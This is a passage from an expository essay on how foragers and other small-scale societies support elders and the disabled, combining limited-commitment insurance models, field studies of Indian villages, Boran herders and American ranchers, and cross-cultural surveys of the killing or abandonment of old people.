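An old person who brings in little food may still help others get more. Older Ache men make bows for boys, and younger hunters call on them to help track wounded animals. Davison and Gurven note that researchers often report expertise in healing, leadership and settling disputes among middle-aged and older adults.

In one BaYaka village, researchers asked all 132 residents over the age of three with whom they had shared foraging skills and the locations of food. *Transmission networks of long-term and short-term knowledge in a foraging society* reports that 8 percent of the links for skills ran in both directions, compared with 45 percent of the links for locations. People mostly passed skills to others of their own age or younger. Those aged 60 and over tended to teach younger adults, who taught children. People of similar ages exchanged most of the information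 about where to find food, and even small children contributed.

Young people therefore seldom repay older ones by teaching them skills. They could repay them with food, but the researchers did not record food. People were also more likely to forget who had taught them than whom they had taught, which would make it hard to keep a fair account. Only eleven residents were 60 or older, so the findings about elders are tentative.

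Davison and Gurven estimated what teaching might be worth by assuming, rather than measuring, that ten years of instruction makes pupils learn twice as fast. With close relatives, perfect cooperation and teachers who lose very little by teaching, the group's annual growth rises from 1 percent to between 1.06 and 1.12 percent, which would add up over centuries. The model also favours older teachers when teaching takes a lot of time, because they give up less food by stopping work to teach.

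Memories of rare disasters are harder to value. Suppose a severe drought comes once in forty years and a woman of 65 remembers which waterhole lasted through the previous one. Her knowledge is worth nothing in most years but might save the whole camp in the next drought. A researcher who stays for a year would probably never see anyone use it. Hagen suggests that older people's knowledge of large territories helped them lead their families to good places to forage. Davison and Gurven point to killer whales, whose females past reproductive age lead the search for food, especially when salmon are scarce. These examples make it plausible that an old forager's memory is valuable, but we can't use them to estimate how many calories it is worth.

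An elder's knowledge gives people a reason to support her only while they still need her for it. Once a woman has told everyone where a waterhole is, they can find it without her. A healer or mediator is harder to replace because people continue to need their work. Dementia can take away both an elder's memories and the ability to do such work.

### The old people who remain to be explained

Much of the support that old foragers receive is either exchange or investment in relatives. A hunter of 55 may still have meat to give away. A grandmother who gathers less than she eats may make up the difference by looking after children while their mother forages, and her family benefits from keeping her healthy. Counting everyone over 60 as a dependant would greatly exaggerate how much unrepaid help foragers give.

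That leaves people who are too frail to forage or mind children, and people with dementia who can no longer teach or advise. They may be few at any one time. In groups neighbouring the Agta studied by Page and colleagues, women aged 45 can expect to live only 14 more years, so many die at about the age when frailty becomes common. But someone who declines slowly can need food and care every day for years.

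Relatives may still feed a frail woman past childbearing out of affection or gratitude, but she gives her family little evolutionary return if she can no longer help her descendants. She also cannot return the food later, as a hunter can after recovering from a fever. She may have fed half the camp when she was younger, but feeding her now will not bring those people any more food.

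## When will self-interested people keep an insurance promise?

A hunter who recovers from a fever can repay the people who fed him, but he may not want to. Suppose two hunters agree that whoever makes a kill will share it. When one of them succeeds, he would eat more that day by keeping all the meat, and no court will make him share. Economists call this problem limited commitment. Because nobody can enforce the promise, a self-interested hunter will share each kill only if losing some meat today seems better to him than losing his partner's help later.

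### Moral duty or self-interest?

The idea grew out of an argument about peasants. The political scientist James Scott thought that villagers in southeast Asia helped each other because they believed in a right to subsistence and a duty to return help. Samuel Popkin replied with evidence that peasants behaved opportunistically. Fafchamps (1992), in *Solidarity Networks in Preindustrial Societies*, observes that Scott couldn't explain why people didn't abuse the system, while Popkin couldn't explain why it existed. The legal scholar Richard Posner reconciled the two views in 1980 by arguing that self-interested people will help each other if they expect a long relationship and would lose more later by cheating than they would gain now.

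The relationship must have no known end. If two hunters knew that today's hunt was their last together, the lucky one would keep his meat. Neither would then have a reason to share the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Fafchamps points out that real people don't know when they will die, so there is nearly always some chance of another round.

Other economists then expressed Posner's argument mathematically. Laczó (2008), in *Riskiness, Risk Aversion, and Risk Sharing*, credits Miles Kimball with first arguing, in his 1988 work on farmers' cooperatives, that the members of a community could share risk voluntarily. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without commitment*, worked out the best arrangement that two self-interested households could sustain and how far it falls short of full sharing.

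### Three units or one

Suppose that in each period one of two partners gets 3 units of food and the other gets 1, and each is equally likely to get the larger amount. They can't store food. Here the value of a meal is the natural logarithm of its size instead of the square root.

If they always share equally, each eats 2 units, worth ln 2, or 0.693. If they eat alone, each gets an average value of (ln 3 + ln 1)/2, or 0.549. Sharing therefore raises each partner's average by 0.144 per period. But today's lucky partner loses ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.405, by sharing, nearly three times the average gain.

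Whether he gives depends on his discount factor, δ, the weight he puts on the next period relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a benefit next period counts 90 percent as much as the same benefit now, and a benefit the period after that counts 81 percent as much. A low discount factor can reflect impatience or doubt that the partnership will last. A perfectly patient man who thinks the partnership has a 10 percent chance of ending before the next period also has a discount factor of 0.9.

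Assume that if he refuses once, the partners never share again. Both then live in autarky, which means eating only what they produce themselves. He will give if

0.405 ≤ 0.144 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 0.144 × δ / (1 − δ)

This is his participation constraint: he must expect to do at least as well by giving as by leaving. It holds if δ is at least about 0.74. When δ is 0.8, future sharing is worth 0.575 to him, so he gives. When δ is 0.7, future sharing is worth only 0.336, so he would rather keep all his food.

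Greater danger makes the promise easier to keep. The table changes how much the partners' harvests differ but leaves the total at 4 units.

| Lucky and unlucky harvests | Cost of sharing equally today | Gain per later period | Lowest δ for equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.032 | 0.87 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.405 | 0.144 | 0.74 |
| 3.5 and 0.5 | 0.560 | 0.413 | 0.58 |

In the riskiest case, the lucky partner has more to give up, but he also has much more to fear from being alone. Fafchamps quotes the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard: "It is scarcity not sufficiency that makes people generous." Laczó shows that this pattern can break down when partners sometimes fail at the same time, because sharing is then less useful.

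### Smaller gifts

Partners who care too little about the future to share equally may still share something, since the lucky one loses little by making a small gift. In the 3-and-1 example, the lucky partner will give at most 0.84 units if δ is 0.7, which leaves him with 2.16 and his partner with 1.84. He will give at most 0.41 units if δ is 0.6, and nothing if it is 0.5 or lower.

A fairly small change in people's patience, or in how long they expect to stay together, can therefore turn full sharing into none. Coate and Ravallion found the same sensitivity in their calculations and remarked on "how sharply the performance varies" (quoted in Genicot and Ray 2003, *Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements*).

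Shame or scolding can make up some of the shortfall. With δ at 0.6, the lucky partner would share equally if refusing also brought a punishment as bad for him as losing 17 percent of one period's food. *Limited Commitment, Social Control and Risk-Sharing Coalitions in Village Economies* similarly concludes that in larger groups the prospect of punishment partly makes up for the lack of binding promises.

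### Help that resembles a loan

In Coate and Ravallion's model, the size of a gift depends only on today's harvests. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, showed that partners can do better if today's gift also affects how they share later. Under their rule, each partner's share of the food stays constant until someone would rather leave. That person's share then rises just enough to make them stay, and the new division continues until someone else is tempted to leave.

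This makes no lasting difference in the 3-and-1 example, because one partner is always lucky and every period resets the shares. It matters when ordinary periods come in between. In an example from Ligon and colleagues, each of two households has a 10 percent chance per period of losing half its income. Suppose normal income is 2 units and δ is 0.95, slightly too low for equal sharing.

When only one household has a loss, equal sharing would require the other to give it 0.5 units. If gifts could depend only on current incomes, the luckier household would give no more than 0.33. Under the rule that Ligon and colleagues propose, it gives 0.47, because it gets a slightly larger share afterwards. The household that received help pays back about 0.04 in each later period when both have 2 units, and half as much when both have a loss.

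The payments stop the next time only one household has a loss. That household receives 0.47 units and then starts making payments, regardless of which household was paying before. By then, the household that was helped first has paid back an average of about 0.18 units, well under half of what it received, and the rest is cancelled. In more complicated cases, a household may have to pay a luckier one because it owes more from an earlier period than it should now receive in help.

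Many villagers have loans like this. Ligon and colleagues describe informal credit with no written records or collateral, in which lenders may delay or forgive repayment if the borrower is in trouble. Such credit falls between the two Maasai customs because receiving help creates an obligation that later misfortune can cancel.

### A test in three Indian villages

Ligon and colleagues tested their model on six years of records from Aurepalle, Shirapur and Kanzara, three farming villages in southern India surveyed between 1975 and 1984. The records covered 34 to 36 households per village. From each household's first-year consumption and later income, they predicted its spending on food and clothing under four assumptions: no sharing, full sharing across the village, gifts that don't depend on past gifts (Coate and Ravallion's model), and gifts that do (their own model). The table shows the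 correlation between predicted and actual consumption, where 1 is perfect.

| Assumption | Aurepalle | Shirapur | Kanzara |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Full sharing | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Gifts without memory | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Past gifts matter | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The model with memory fitted the data best in every village, but only slightly better than the model without memory. It also had an extra number that the researchers could adjust to improve the fit. The results are much better evidence that people limit what they promise than that they remember past gifts in the way the model predicts.

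The model also couldn't match both how much each household consumed and how its consumption responded to changes in income. When a household's share of village income rose or fell, its share of consumption moved by about 28 percent as much in Aurepalle, 12 percent in Shirapur and 13 percent in Kanzara. When Ligon and colleagues fitted the model to how much each household consumed, it predicted almost no movement. When they fitted it to changes in households' consumption shares instead, it predicted movements of about 13 percent in all three villages, which is close to the real figures in Shirapur and Kanzara but less than half the figure in Aurepalle. That version also greatly overstated inequality, because rich households consumed less than it predicted.

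Savings may explain part of the failure. The model leaves them out, yet recorded income in Aurepalle was between 1.6 and 2.9 times recorded consumption. The researchers scaled all incomes down to make the two match. Rich households might also give more than self-interest requires. Ligon and colleagues cite a study of India and Pakistan in which altruism made it easier for people to sustain insurance, although research in the Philippines found little sign of it.

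### Who breaks a promise in private?

*Risk Pooling, Commitment, and Information* (Barr 2003) reports an experiment that varied how easily people could break their promises, with 678 participants in 23 Zimbabwean villages. Each person chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 100 Zimbabwean dollars to an even chance of 400 or nothing. A day of casual labour paid about 200. Participants played again the next day, and in 20 of the villages they could first form groups that would split all their winnings equally.

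In eight villages, nobody could leave a group after joining. In six others, people could leave secretly once they knew their own winnings, and in the remaining six they could leave only by raising a hand in front of everyone.

| Rule | Joined a group | Lucky members who left |
|---|---|---|
| No leaving | 69% | Not possible |
| Leaving in secret | 41% (64 of 157) | 7 of 32 |
| Leaving in public | 36% (66 of 183) | 1 of 34 |

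As the theory predicts, people shared much less when others could back out. Members of groups with binding agreements also took bigger gambles, while members of the other groups took no more risk than people who played alone.

But 25 of the 32 lucky people who could have left in secret still shared their winnings. If they had cared only about money and been sure nobody would find out, all of them should have left. Barr cautions that villagers chose whom to group with, so they may have excluded anyone they didn't trust. Even so, something other than fear of losing future help seems to have led most of these 32 people to share.

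When people had to leave a sharing group in public, almost none left. But about the same proportion joined as when leaving was secret, and the groups were smaller, with none larger than five. Barr suggests that people may have feared being shamed if they gave in to the temptation to leave, or having to quarrel with a neighbour who did. People may therefore prefer not to know exactly who has let them down.

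Barr compared the game's groups in five villages with records of which households helped each other in real life. In four villages the two were related, but only weakly.

### Groups that could break away

The models so far assume that anyone who breaks a promise ends up alone. In a larger group, several lucky people could leave together and insure each other. Suppose ten of a camp's thirty hunters make kills on the same day. If they leave together, they keep the meat they would have had to share with the other twenty and still have a pool of ten, which removes nearly as much risk as a pool of thirty.

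Genicot and Ray studied whether insurance groups can last when some members could break away to form a smaller group. A breakaway group is a real danger only if it could last, so they started with individuals and worked upwards, checking whether each size of group could resist every smaller group that could last. They proved that under any given conditions there is a limit to how large a lasting group can be.

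In one example, ten people each have a 40 percent chance of getting 3 units and otherwise get 2. If people could leave only one at a time, all ten could stay together and get 85 percent of the benefit of full sharing. If they can leave in groups, only groups of two or three last. The best they can do then is split into three groups of three, with one person left alone, and get an average of 34 percent of the benefit.

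Greater risk can now break up a sharing group, the opposite of its effect in the two-person example. It makes people keener to share, but it also makes small groups more durable, so they can more easily break away from the large one. In another of Genicot and Ray's examples, a group of three holds together when risk is moderate, breaks up when risk is higher because two of its members could manage without the third, and holds together again when risk is higher still.

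*Risk-Sharing in Village Economies Revisited* (Bold and Broer, 2015) applied this idea to the Indian villages. In the standard model, a household with a good harvest gets to consume more because it can threaten to leave. The rest of the village cushions the loss of a household with a bad harvest, which cannot make that threat. Consumption should therefore respond more to good harvests than to bad ones. In the data, the two responses were much more alike, which is what happens in very small groups, where one household's gain is another's loss.

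Bold and Broer found that groups of two to four households fitted the data best. Their later summary, *Economic risk sharing revisited*, gives four or five. They inferred these sizes from income and consumption and did not observe the groups. But Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) quote a study of the rural Philippines which found that households got help mainly from friends and relatives, and that the village as a whole did not seem to insure its members.

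### Does this apply to foraging camps?

The theory suits foragers better than farmers in one way. It usually assumes that people can't store food, which is nearly true of a mobile camp but was false in Aurepalle. People with stored food have less to fear from losing others' help, so they have less reason to keep a promise to share. Gardens and shops may weaken foragers' need to keep promises in the same way, which could be part of why the Ache share less widely on the reservation than on treks.

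Foragers also get another chance to share much sooner than farmers do. If someone values food next year at 74 percent of the same food this year, then at the same steady rate they value food next week at more than 99 percent of the same food this week. Impatience is therefore unlikely to stop two hunters from sharing their kills with each other. The greater risk to their arrangement is that one of them will move away.

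In the 3-and-1 example, perfectly patient partners would share equally if they expected to stay together for about four periods on average. If a period is a day, almost any camp lasts long enough. But in the example with a 10 percent chance of losing half one's income, they would have to expect to stay together for about 28 periods. If a period is a month and illness causes the loss, that is more than two years. Since foragers often change camps, insurance against illness works only if people expect to meet again, or if neighbours will help a newcomer because he helped others elsewhere.

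A man who refuses to share may also join another camp. If its members share with him at once, he loses nothing by refusing, so he has no self-interested reason to share. But a short exclusion is enough to give him one. With δ at 0.9, the lucky partner in the 3-and-1 example would share equally if refusing meant eating alone for four periods before anyone shared with him again. The Ache practice of not welcoming idle men on later treks could therefore be an effective punishment even if those men eventually found other companions.

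Such punishment works only if people know who refused. Fafchamps notes that farmers can judge a neighbour's standing crop fairly well, but not his earnings from a job elsewhere, and that villagers are very secretive about their grain and livestock. A forager can hardly hide a large kill such as a giraffe, though he can eat honey before he gets home. Camp members therefore know more about each other's large kills than villagers know about each other's savings.

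To enforce an insurance promise, people need to know who refused to share and be able to deny him food. Hawkes and colleagues doubt that Hadza hunters can withhold food in this way. Players in the Agta giving game did control the shares, and the results fit the theory better, since people in more stable camps gave more away.

The theory of breakaway groups fits the narrow sharing in the Hiwi village and on the Ache reservation, but it fits Ache treks less well because nearly the whole band shares on them. Hunters who left a band would also lose companions who help them chase game, and this may hold the band together when insurance alone would not. Genicot and Ray also assume that people who break away can't team up with members of other groups, although foragers regularly do so by changing camps.

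## Can insurance cover people who will never recover?

A self-interested hunter may feed a partner with a broken leg because he hopes to get meat from him later, but he loses that reason if the leg will never heal.

### Waiting for a partner to recover

Take the partners who get 3 units and 1 unit of food, and suppose δ is 0.95. One falls ill and gets 1 unit every period, while the other always gets 3. Each period, the sick man has a chance p of recovering by the next, after which both return to equal luck and equal sharing. If the healthy man refuses to help, they never share again.

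This is an illustration, not a published result. It assumes that the healthy man cares only about his own food, has no other partners and never falls ill.

Giving one unit costs him 0.405 today. Once his partner recovers, sharing is worth 0.144 per period to him, or 0.144/(1 − 0.95) = 2.88 in total. He will therefore give a full unit only if

0.95 × p × 2.88 ≥ 0.405

If his partner is still sick next period, he faces the same choice again, and at the break-even point that choice is worth nothing to him. The condition holds if p is at least about 0.15, so that the expected wait for recovery is at most about seven periods. When recovery is less likely, he will still give a little.

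| Chance of recovery per period | Expected wait | Most he will give per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7 periods | 1 unit |
| 0.10 | 10 periods | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 20 periods | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 100 periods | 0.08 |
| 0 | Forever | Nothing |

The sick man could promise more than half of his later kills in return, which would justify somewhat larger gifts. A more patient partner would also give more. If δ is 0.99, a full unit is worth giving even when p is 0.03, an expected wait of about 35 periods. As a rough rule for this example, patient partners will share equally through an illness if they expect it to last no more than a third as long as their partnership. The Shiwiar who spent a year disabled by a snakebite would have needed a partner who expected to stay for about three years. But if p is zero, the sick man will never recover, so neither a more patient partner nor a larger promised share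 would justify a gift.

Neighbours seldom know p. Suppose they think there is an 80 percent chance that a wound can heal, with a 30 percent chance of healing in each period, and a 20 percent chance that it never will. Each period without recovery makes it more likely that the wound will never heal. After four such periods the two possibilities are about equally likely, and the chance of recovery by the next period has fallen from 24 percent to just under 15. A partner who has been giving a full unit now has reason to give less, although the sick man needs as much as before.

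### A rule for the whole camp

Unlike two partners, the members of a camp could agree that the able will feed anyone who becomes disabled, and that anyone who refuses will get nothing if he becomes disabled himself. The disabled person never has to repay the people who feed him, because others will feed them if they become disabled.

Here is a second illustration. Suppose that following the rule costs each able person k per period, measured in value and not in kilograms. In each period he has a chance q of becoming permanently disabled. He would then value the camp's support at b per period, and would survive from each period to the next with probability s. With δ at 0.95 again, a self-interested person will follow the rule only if

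0.95qb / (1 − 0.95s) ≥ k

The left side is what his own cover is worth to him today. The calculation assumes that there is always someone to feed, that everyone knows who has refused, and that refusers lose only their disability cover.

If q is 0.01 and s is 0.9, b must be at least about 15 times k. It can be that large when many people help feed one person. Suppose ten able people have 2 units of food each, and a disabled person can get only 0.5. If each of the ten gives 0.1 units, the disabled person has 1.5. On the logarithmic scale, the disabled person's gain is 21 times each giver's loss, so the rule holds. If only five people provide the same support, the gain is about 10 times each giver's loss, and the rule fails. A large enough camp could therefore support someone whom no single partner would.

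When q is zero, the left side is also zero. The givers then have no insurance cover to lose, however much the support is worth to the person who gets it.

The camp could threaten a harsher penalty, such as cutting refusers out of ordinary meat sharing. This can work even when q is zero. In the 3-and-1 example, if refusing meant the end of the partnership, each partner would give as much as 0.22 units every period, or 11 percent of what he eats, to a third person who will never produce anything.

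This threat is weak because the able people who must carry it out would also suffer from it. If a small band drives away a good hunter for refusing to feed a disabled man, everyone else's diet becomes less steady. The others will be tempted to forgive the hunter, and if he expects that, he has no reason to share. Fafchamps suggests that fines are more believable than exclusion, since the people who impose them gain from them.

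Fafchamps also raises the harder objection that once one member is disabled, the others would do better to form a new pool without that person. If they can do this freely, and everyone foresees it, nobody can count on being looked after. He leaves open whether people can prevent such new pools in practice.

I think the answer depends on what the able would lose by abandoning someone. If they abandon a hunter with a crushed leg, each of them learns what will happen if his own leg is crushed. They can promise to treat one another better, but they have just broken that promise to him. If nobody believes the new promise, they have all lost their insurance, and the formula above again describes their choice. The able are much freer to abandon someone whose condition they could never share, because they learn less from it about how they would be treated.

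### Which disabilities can people insure against?

People can insure against a permanent disability before it happens if those who would provide the food face the same risk. A fall from a tree or a snakebite could permanently lame any hunter. The others would then be giving food that the injured hunter cannot repay, but they have a selfish reason to continue as long as they could be disabled too and believe the rule of feeding disabled people will last.

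If a child is born unable to walk, however, q is zero for every adult in the camp, because none of them can still develop a condition that begins at birth. Even if couples had agreed to insure each other against having such a child, a couple would have no further reason to contribute after having their last child. The same is true of any condition the givers can no longer develop, such as the effects of a childhood disease they have survived and cannot catch again.

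Old age falls in between. Most able adults can expect to benefit from support in old age if they live long enough, but the young have to wait a long time for it. With a δ of 0.95 per year, a meal forty years from now counts for 13 percent of a meal today, and one in ten years counts for 60 percent. A man of 55 therefore has much more reason than a man of 25 to defend a rule that the old must be fed.

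Fafchamps thinks young people are more likely to abandon the old than the old are to neglect their duties. Old people depend on others' goodwill but can do little to punish young people who ignore them. He suggests this is partly why many farming and herding societies give elders authority over land and livestock. Mobile foragers own little of either, so their old people have less to bargain with.

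A broad rule might protect people whom a narrow one would leave out. If a camp feeds everyone who can't feed themselves, nobody has to argue about whose disability counts, and an injured hunter needn't worry about being put in the wrong category. A child disabled from birth could also benefit. But self-interested people would keep the broad rule only while identifying whom to exclude was more trouble than feeding the child, and a disability from birth is one of the easiest to distinguish from other disabilities.

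### Ranchers who don't ask to be repaid

The best evidence on these questions comes from people who are not foragers, such as American cattle ranchers. Near the Mexican border, a single family usually runs a ranch of many square miles and can't brand or ship all its cattle alone. *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game* describes how neighbours, who may live two hours' drive apart, agree on dates and help each other with this work. Helpers expect a meal on the day and the same help on their own ranch later.

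Cronk, Guevara Beltrán and colleagues interviewed and surveyed ranchers in Hidalgo County, New Mexico, and Cochise County, Arizona, for *A Solidarity-Type World* (2021). Most expected something in return for help with branding, but most did not expect repayment for help with an unpredictable need such as an injury. *Beyond transactions* (Ayers and Aktipis, 2025) reports the same pattern in an online study of people in the United States.

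This fits the idea of insurance. Aktipis and colleagues noted that people who can foresee their needs can simply trade. A rancher who helps an injured neighbour without asking for repayment may still benefit from living where people do this. Cronk told the John Templeton Foundation that ranchers want to keep all the local ranches going "because they need each other."

That reason applies better to a rancher who will be back at work in the spring than to one who will have to sell up. The ranchers' distinction between predictable and unpredictable needs doesn't separate the two, because both have had an accident. A permanent disability also starts as an unpredictable need and becomes a predictable one. Nobody could have foreseen the accident, but a year later everyone knows that the man will need help again next week.

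Two of Cronk's principles for effective risk pooling are that members should agree to use the pool only for unpredictable needs, not routine ones, and that people should be able to choose their partners. Both help keep a pool going, but people could use either to justify excluding someone with a lifelong disability, whose needs are predictable and large.

Ranchers with more relatives in the area, and those who belonged to more religious and civic organizations, said they helped others more often. Some of the help after accidents may therefore come from family feeling or a sense of duty, and these motives could also lead people to help a neighbour who will never ranch again.

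### When herders are too poor to help

Researchers have asked more directly whether the Boran, cattle herders in southern Ethiopia, help people who are unlikely to recover. An earlier study followed 55 households over 17 years and found that herds below a threshold of 15 to 20 cattle tended towards about 1 animal, while larger herds tended towards 35 to 40. Families below the threshold couldn't migrate in search of water and grass, so they stayed near their base camps, where the pasture soon deteriorated and their herds shrank further.

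In *Informal insurance in the presence of poverty traps*, Santos and Barrett (2006) surveyed 119 households in four Boran communities. They gave each respondent the names of randomly chosen people from the same survey and asked whether the respondent knew them and would give them cattle if asked. Respondents were willing to give to just under a quarter of the people they knew.

Respondents were more willing to give to someone who had recently lost cattle, as an insurer would be, but this depended on how many animals the person had left. A loss made people more likely to get an offer if they still had 5 to 14 cattle. It did not help those left with fewer than five, and people who had lost their whole herd were less likely than others to get an offer. Even among people with 5 to 14 cattle who had suffered a loss, respondents offered nothing to those whom Santos and Barrett rated in the bottom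 quarter for herding skill.

The destitute were unlikely to recover. Santos and Barrett simulated how herds would change over ten years if their owners received one animal. Someone who started with fewer than seven cattle had less than a 1 percent chance of ending up with more than 30. For someone who started with 22 or more, the chance was about 35 to 45 percent. Only owners who started with between 7 and 22 cattle had a lasting gain of more than the one animal they were given.

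This looks like the table of recovery chances, with help going to people who have had bad luck but can still recover. However, people who wanted only to be repaid should have preferred the recipients with the best prospects. Instead, the offers depended more on how much a gift would improve someone's future herd than on how large that herd would be. Santos and Barrett suggest that people who gain more from a gift may feel more grateful and be more likely to return it. But a kind herder with one cow to spare might also give it to the person it would help most in the long run. Their model leaves out altruism, so the results are better evidence of who is excluded from cattle gifts than of why.

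The survey also measured what people said they would do. People actually made only 15 gifts between 2000 and 2003, most of them of one or two animals. Someone who wouldn't give cattle to a destitute neighbour might still give him milk, so we can't conclude that the Boran let such people starve.

A later paper, *Persistent poverty and informal credit* (Santos and Barrett, 2011), gives some support to the main finding. It found that Boran herders also made loans in response to losses only if the borrower was not "too poor".

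People can also drop out of the network before anyone refuses them, because potential givers do not know them. In the 2006 study, respondents did not know nearly 14 percent of the people named to them, and they were willing to give cattle in only 3 of these 68 cases. People with no cattle were less likely to be known, perhaps because they stay behind when others migrate, but this result weakened after Santos and Barrett allowed for some people being better known than others.

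*Rethinking vulnerability and humanitarian assistance in the pastoral drylands*, a more recent paper on northern Kenya and southern Ethiopia, reports that people find the rules of mutual help harder to apply to families that are regularly too poor to reciprocate. But it also describes solidarity and sharing among relatives as an important part of how people cope with crises.

A study of Mosuo farmers in China, *Kinship underlies costly cooperation in Mosuo villages*, found that households with more children per working member were less likely to get help on their farms, though they were no less likely to give it. These households most needed extra workers but had the fewest to offer in return. Farm work is fairly predictable, so people may treat help with it as a trade, as ranchers do with branding.

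### Rich partners and famines

*Informal Insurance and Income Inequality* (Laczó 2008) shows why self-interest can make a richer partner less generous, even though the richer partner would hardly miss the food. In the simulation, a poor household gets either 1.5 or 2.5 units of income per period. A rich household gets 2.5 or 3.5 at first, and Laczó then raises its income in steps to 14 or 15 without making it more variable.

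As the rich household got richer, it could cope better alone, so it shared less risk with the poor one. The poor household could end up worse off even though its own income hadn't changed and the two had more food between them. It also received no subsidy. On average it ate slightly less than it produced, in effect giving up some food in exchange for insurance.

In a second simulation, Laczó assumed that both households needed a minimum amount to live on. As this minimum rose, the poor household got more protection from bad periods but gave up more of its average consumption to compensate the rich one. A disabled person who produces nothing couldn't offer any such compensation.

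Laczó cites research in rural China which found that when a household's income changed, its consumption changed by about 40 percent of that amount among the poorest households, compared with 10 percent among the richest. This may be partly because others exclude the poor from insurance, but rich households also have savings to draw on.

Fafchamps describes rich patrons who promise to keep poorer households from starving in exchange for labour, small gifts and useful information. A person too disabled to work has less to offer a patron, though he might still pass on news.

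Famines can turn people who were once good partners into people nobody expects to recover. Fafchamps argues that after repeated droughts, poor families have sold their animals and tools and may be too malnourished to work. Better-off villagers then gain by cutting them off, and when one influential person does so, others may follow. The poor can't refuse to join a network that might abandon them, because they need it to get through ordinary years. Fafchamps thinks this would help explain why destitute people often leave villages with strong traditions of mutual help and move to cities, but he says the idea needs more research.

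Fafchamps's article also gives evidence that people help those who might seem poor partners. In many farming communities, relatives and friends work in the fields of the sick and the old. He points out that saving a crop this way is less of a burden than feeding the family after the crop fails. This gives villagers a self-interested reason to help only if they would otherwise have to feed the family, so that reason depends on a rule that nobody should go hungry.

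### From herders to foragers

A Hadza forager with no food and few possessions can go hunting tomorrow if he is healthy, but a Boran herder who has no cattle may stay poor for decades even if he is healthy. The nearest forager equivalent to a destitute herder is someone who is no longer physically or mentally able to get food. In principle, neighbours could restore the herder's livelihood by giving him fifteen or twenty cattle, but gifts of meat cannot restore a forager's ability to get food after a disabling spinal injury. Judged only by the chance of repayment, the disabled forager's prospects are therefore worse.

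But a disabled forager asks for much less than a destitute herder does. A herder who gives away a cow also loses its future calves, whereas a hunter with surplus meat loses little by sharing it. A disabled forager might therefore eat well in camps where a destitute herder would get no cattle, at least while meat is plentiful. He would be in most danger when food is short or the camp has to move, because feeding or carrying him is then a much greater burden on the others.

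## How have foraging peoples treated members who can no longer produce?

Several researchers have compared anthropologists' descriptions of how dozens of societies treated their old and infirm. Many societies killed or abandoned some of their old people, but often the same societies also fed and respected old people.

### How common were killing and abandonment?

Leo Simmons made the first large comparison in a 1945 book, using accounts of 71 peoples to compare 56 aspects of old people's lives. In *Aging in Primitive Societies* (1962), he wrote that violent deaths of old people were reported as customary among nearly a third of these peoples. Anthony Glascock's later survey found killing of old people in about a fifth of societies, according to Sokolovsky's *Status of Older People*. *Gerontocide*, an entry in UIA's encyclopedia of world problems, cites another comparison that looked only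 at infirm old people.

| Survey | Peoples compared | Killed some old people | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons | 71 | Nearly a third | Abandonment "fairly frequent" |
| Glascock | A worldwide sample | About a fifth | 84% treated some old people unsupportively |
| Survey cited by UIA | About 95 | 13 (14%) | 9 (9%) abandoned or exposed them |

These are percentages of societies, and the percentage of old people who died this way could be far lower. Suppose a fifth of societies sometimes kill frail old people, and each of those societies kills one in ten of them. If every society has the same number of frail old people, 2 percent of all frail old people die this way.

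Missing information makes the figures harder to interpret. Rudmin (2006), in *Cross-Cultural Correlates of the Ownership of Private Property*, reanalysed 63 of the 71 peoples and found usable scores for killing in only 36. If the sources on the others don't mention the subject, "nearly a third" of all the peoples could be about half of those with any information on it. But the sources probably overrepresent places where something shocking happened, because a traveller who saw a family feeding its grandmother might not have written it down.

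The samples also mix foragers with other societies, so none of these percentages is a rate for foragers alone. Simmons included foragers such as the Inuit, but also the Aztecs, the Incas and the medieval Norse.

### The intact and the decrepit

Glascock distinguished "intact" old people, who can still do what is expected of an adult, from "decrepit" ones, who struggle with even the most basic tasks. Small-scale societies often consider people old from around forty, usually because their work or social role has changed. Most old people in these societies are therefore intact, and some produce more food than they eat. Sokolovsky reports that societies that killed old people or hastened their deaths in other ways mostly did so to the decrepit.

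The same society could both honour and kill its old people. The Chukchi of Siberia, who herd reindeer and hunt sea mammals, believed that reindeer milk harmed the young, which left more of it for the old. TED's *What it's like to grow old in different parts of the world* describes a Chukchi custom in which an old person in poor health asks a close relative to kill them.

Other peoples had names for the last stage of life, such as the "useless stage" or the "sleeping period". Simmons thought that few people reached this stage and almost none lived long in it, because they soon died naturally if the group did nothing. But a person who can't get food will die quickly unless somebody feeds them, so some of the deaths he attributed to nature may have happened because relatives stopped helping.

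### When the camp moves on

Hill, Hurtado and Walker (2007) point out in *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* that sick or injured mobile foragers often have to recover or die before their band moves on in search of food. How long they have varies greatly. An Ache band that moved at least every four days would have to carry someone who couldn't walk at least ninety times a year, while Hadza who move camp every six to eight weeks would have to do so fewer than ten times.

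The Ache are also among the best-known examples of foragers who killed old people. When they lived in the forest, old men who could no longer keep up went off to die on what the Ache called the "white man's road", and men killed old women by breaking their necks. TED takes this description from the writer Jared Diamond, who relied on fieldwork by Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado. One man told Hill and Hurtado that he used to kill old women himself, and a first-hand account like this is much stronger evidence than a rumour about a neighbouring people.

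On the reservation, by contrast, Ache people fed the man who was sick for four years. Settling down may have made long-term care easier, but he was also probably young and known for his generosity.

Rudmin's analysis gives some support to the idea that moving matters. He compared the abandonment scores with three measures of how far each people recognised private property. Abandonment was rarer where property rights were stronger, with correlations of −0.38 to −0.60 for old men and −0.33 to −0.57 for old women. The correlations for killing, −0.05 to −0.23, were too weak to distinguish from zero.

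Peoples with stronger property rights also farmed more, depended less on hunting and gathering, and lived in more permanent settlements. The scores offer no clearer separation between foragers and farmers. A settled family doesn't have to choose between carrying a frail grandfather and leaving him behind, though it could still kill him. But an old farmer who owns land also has something his children want. Old men received more support from their families where property rights were stronger, but not more from the wider community, which suggests that ownership mattered too.

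### The Arctic

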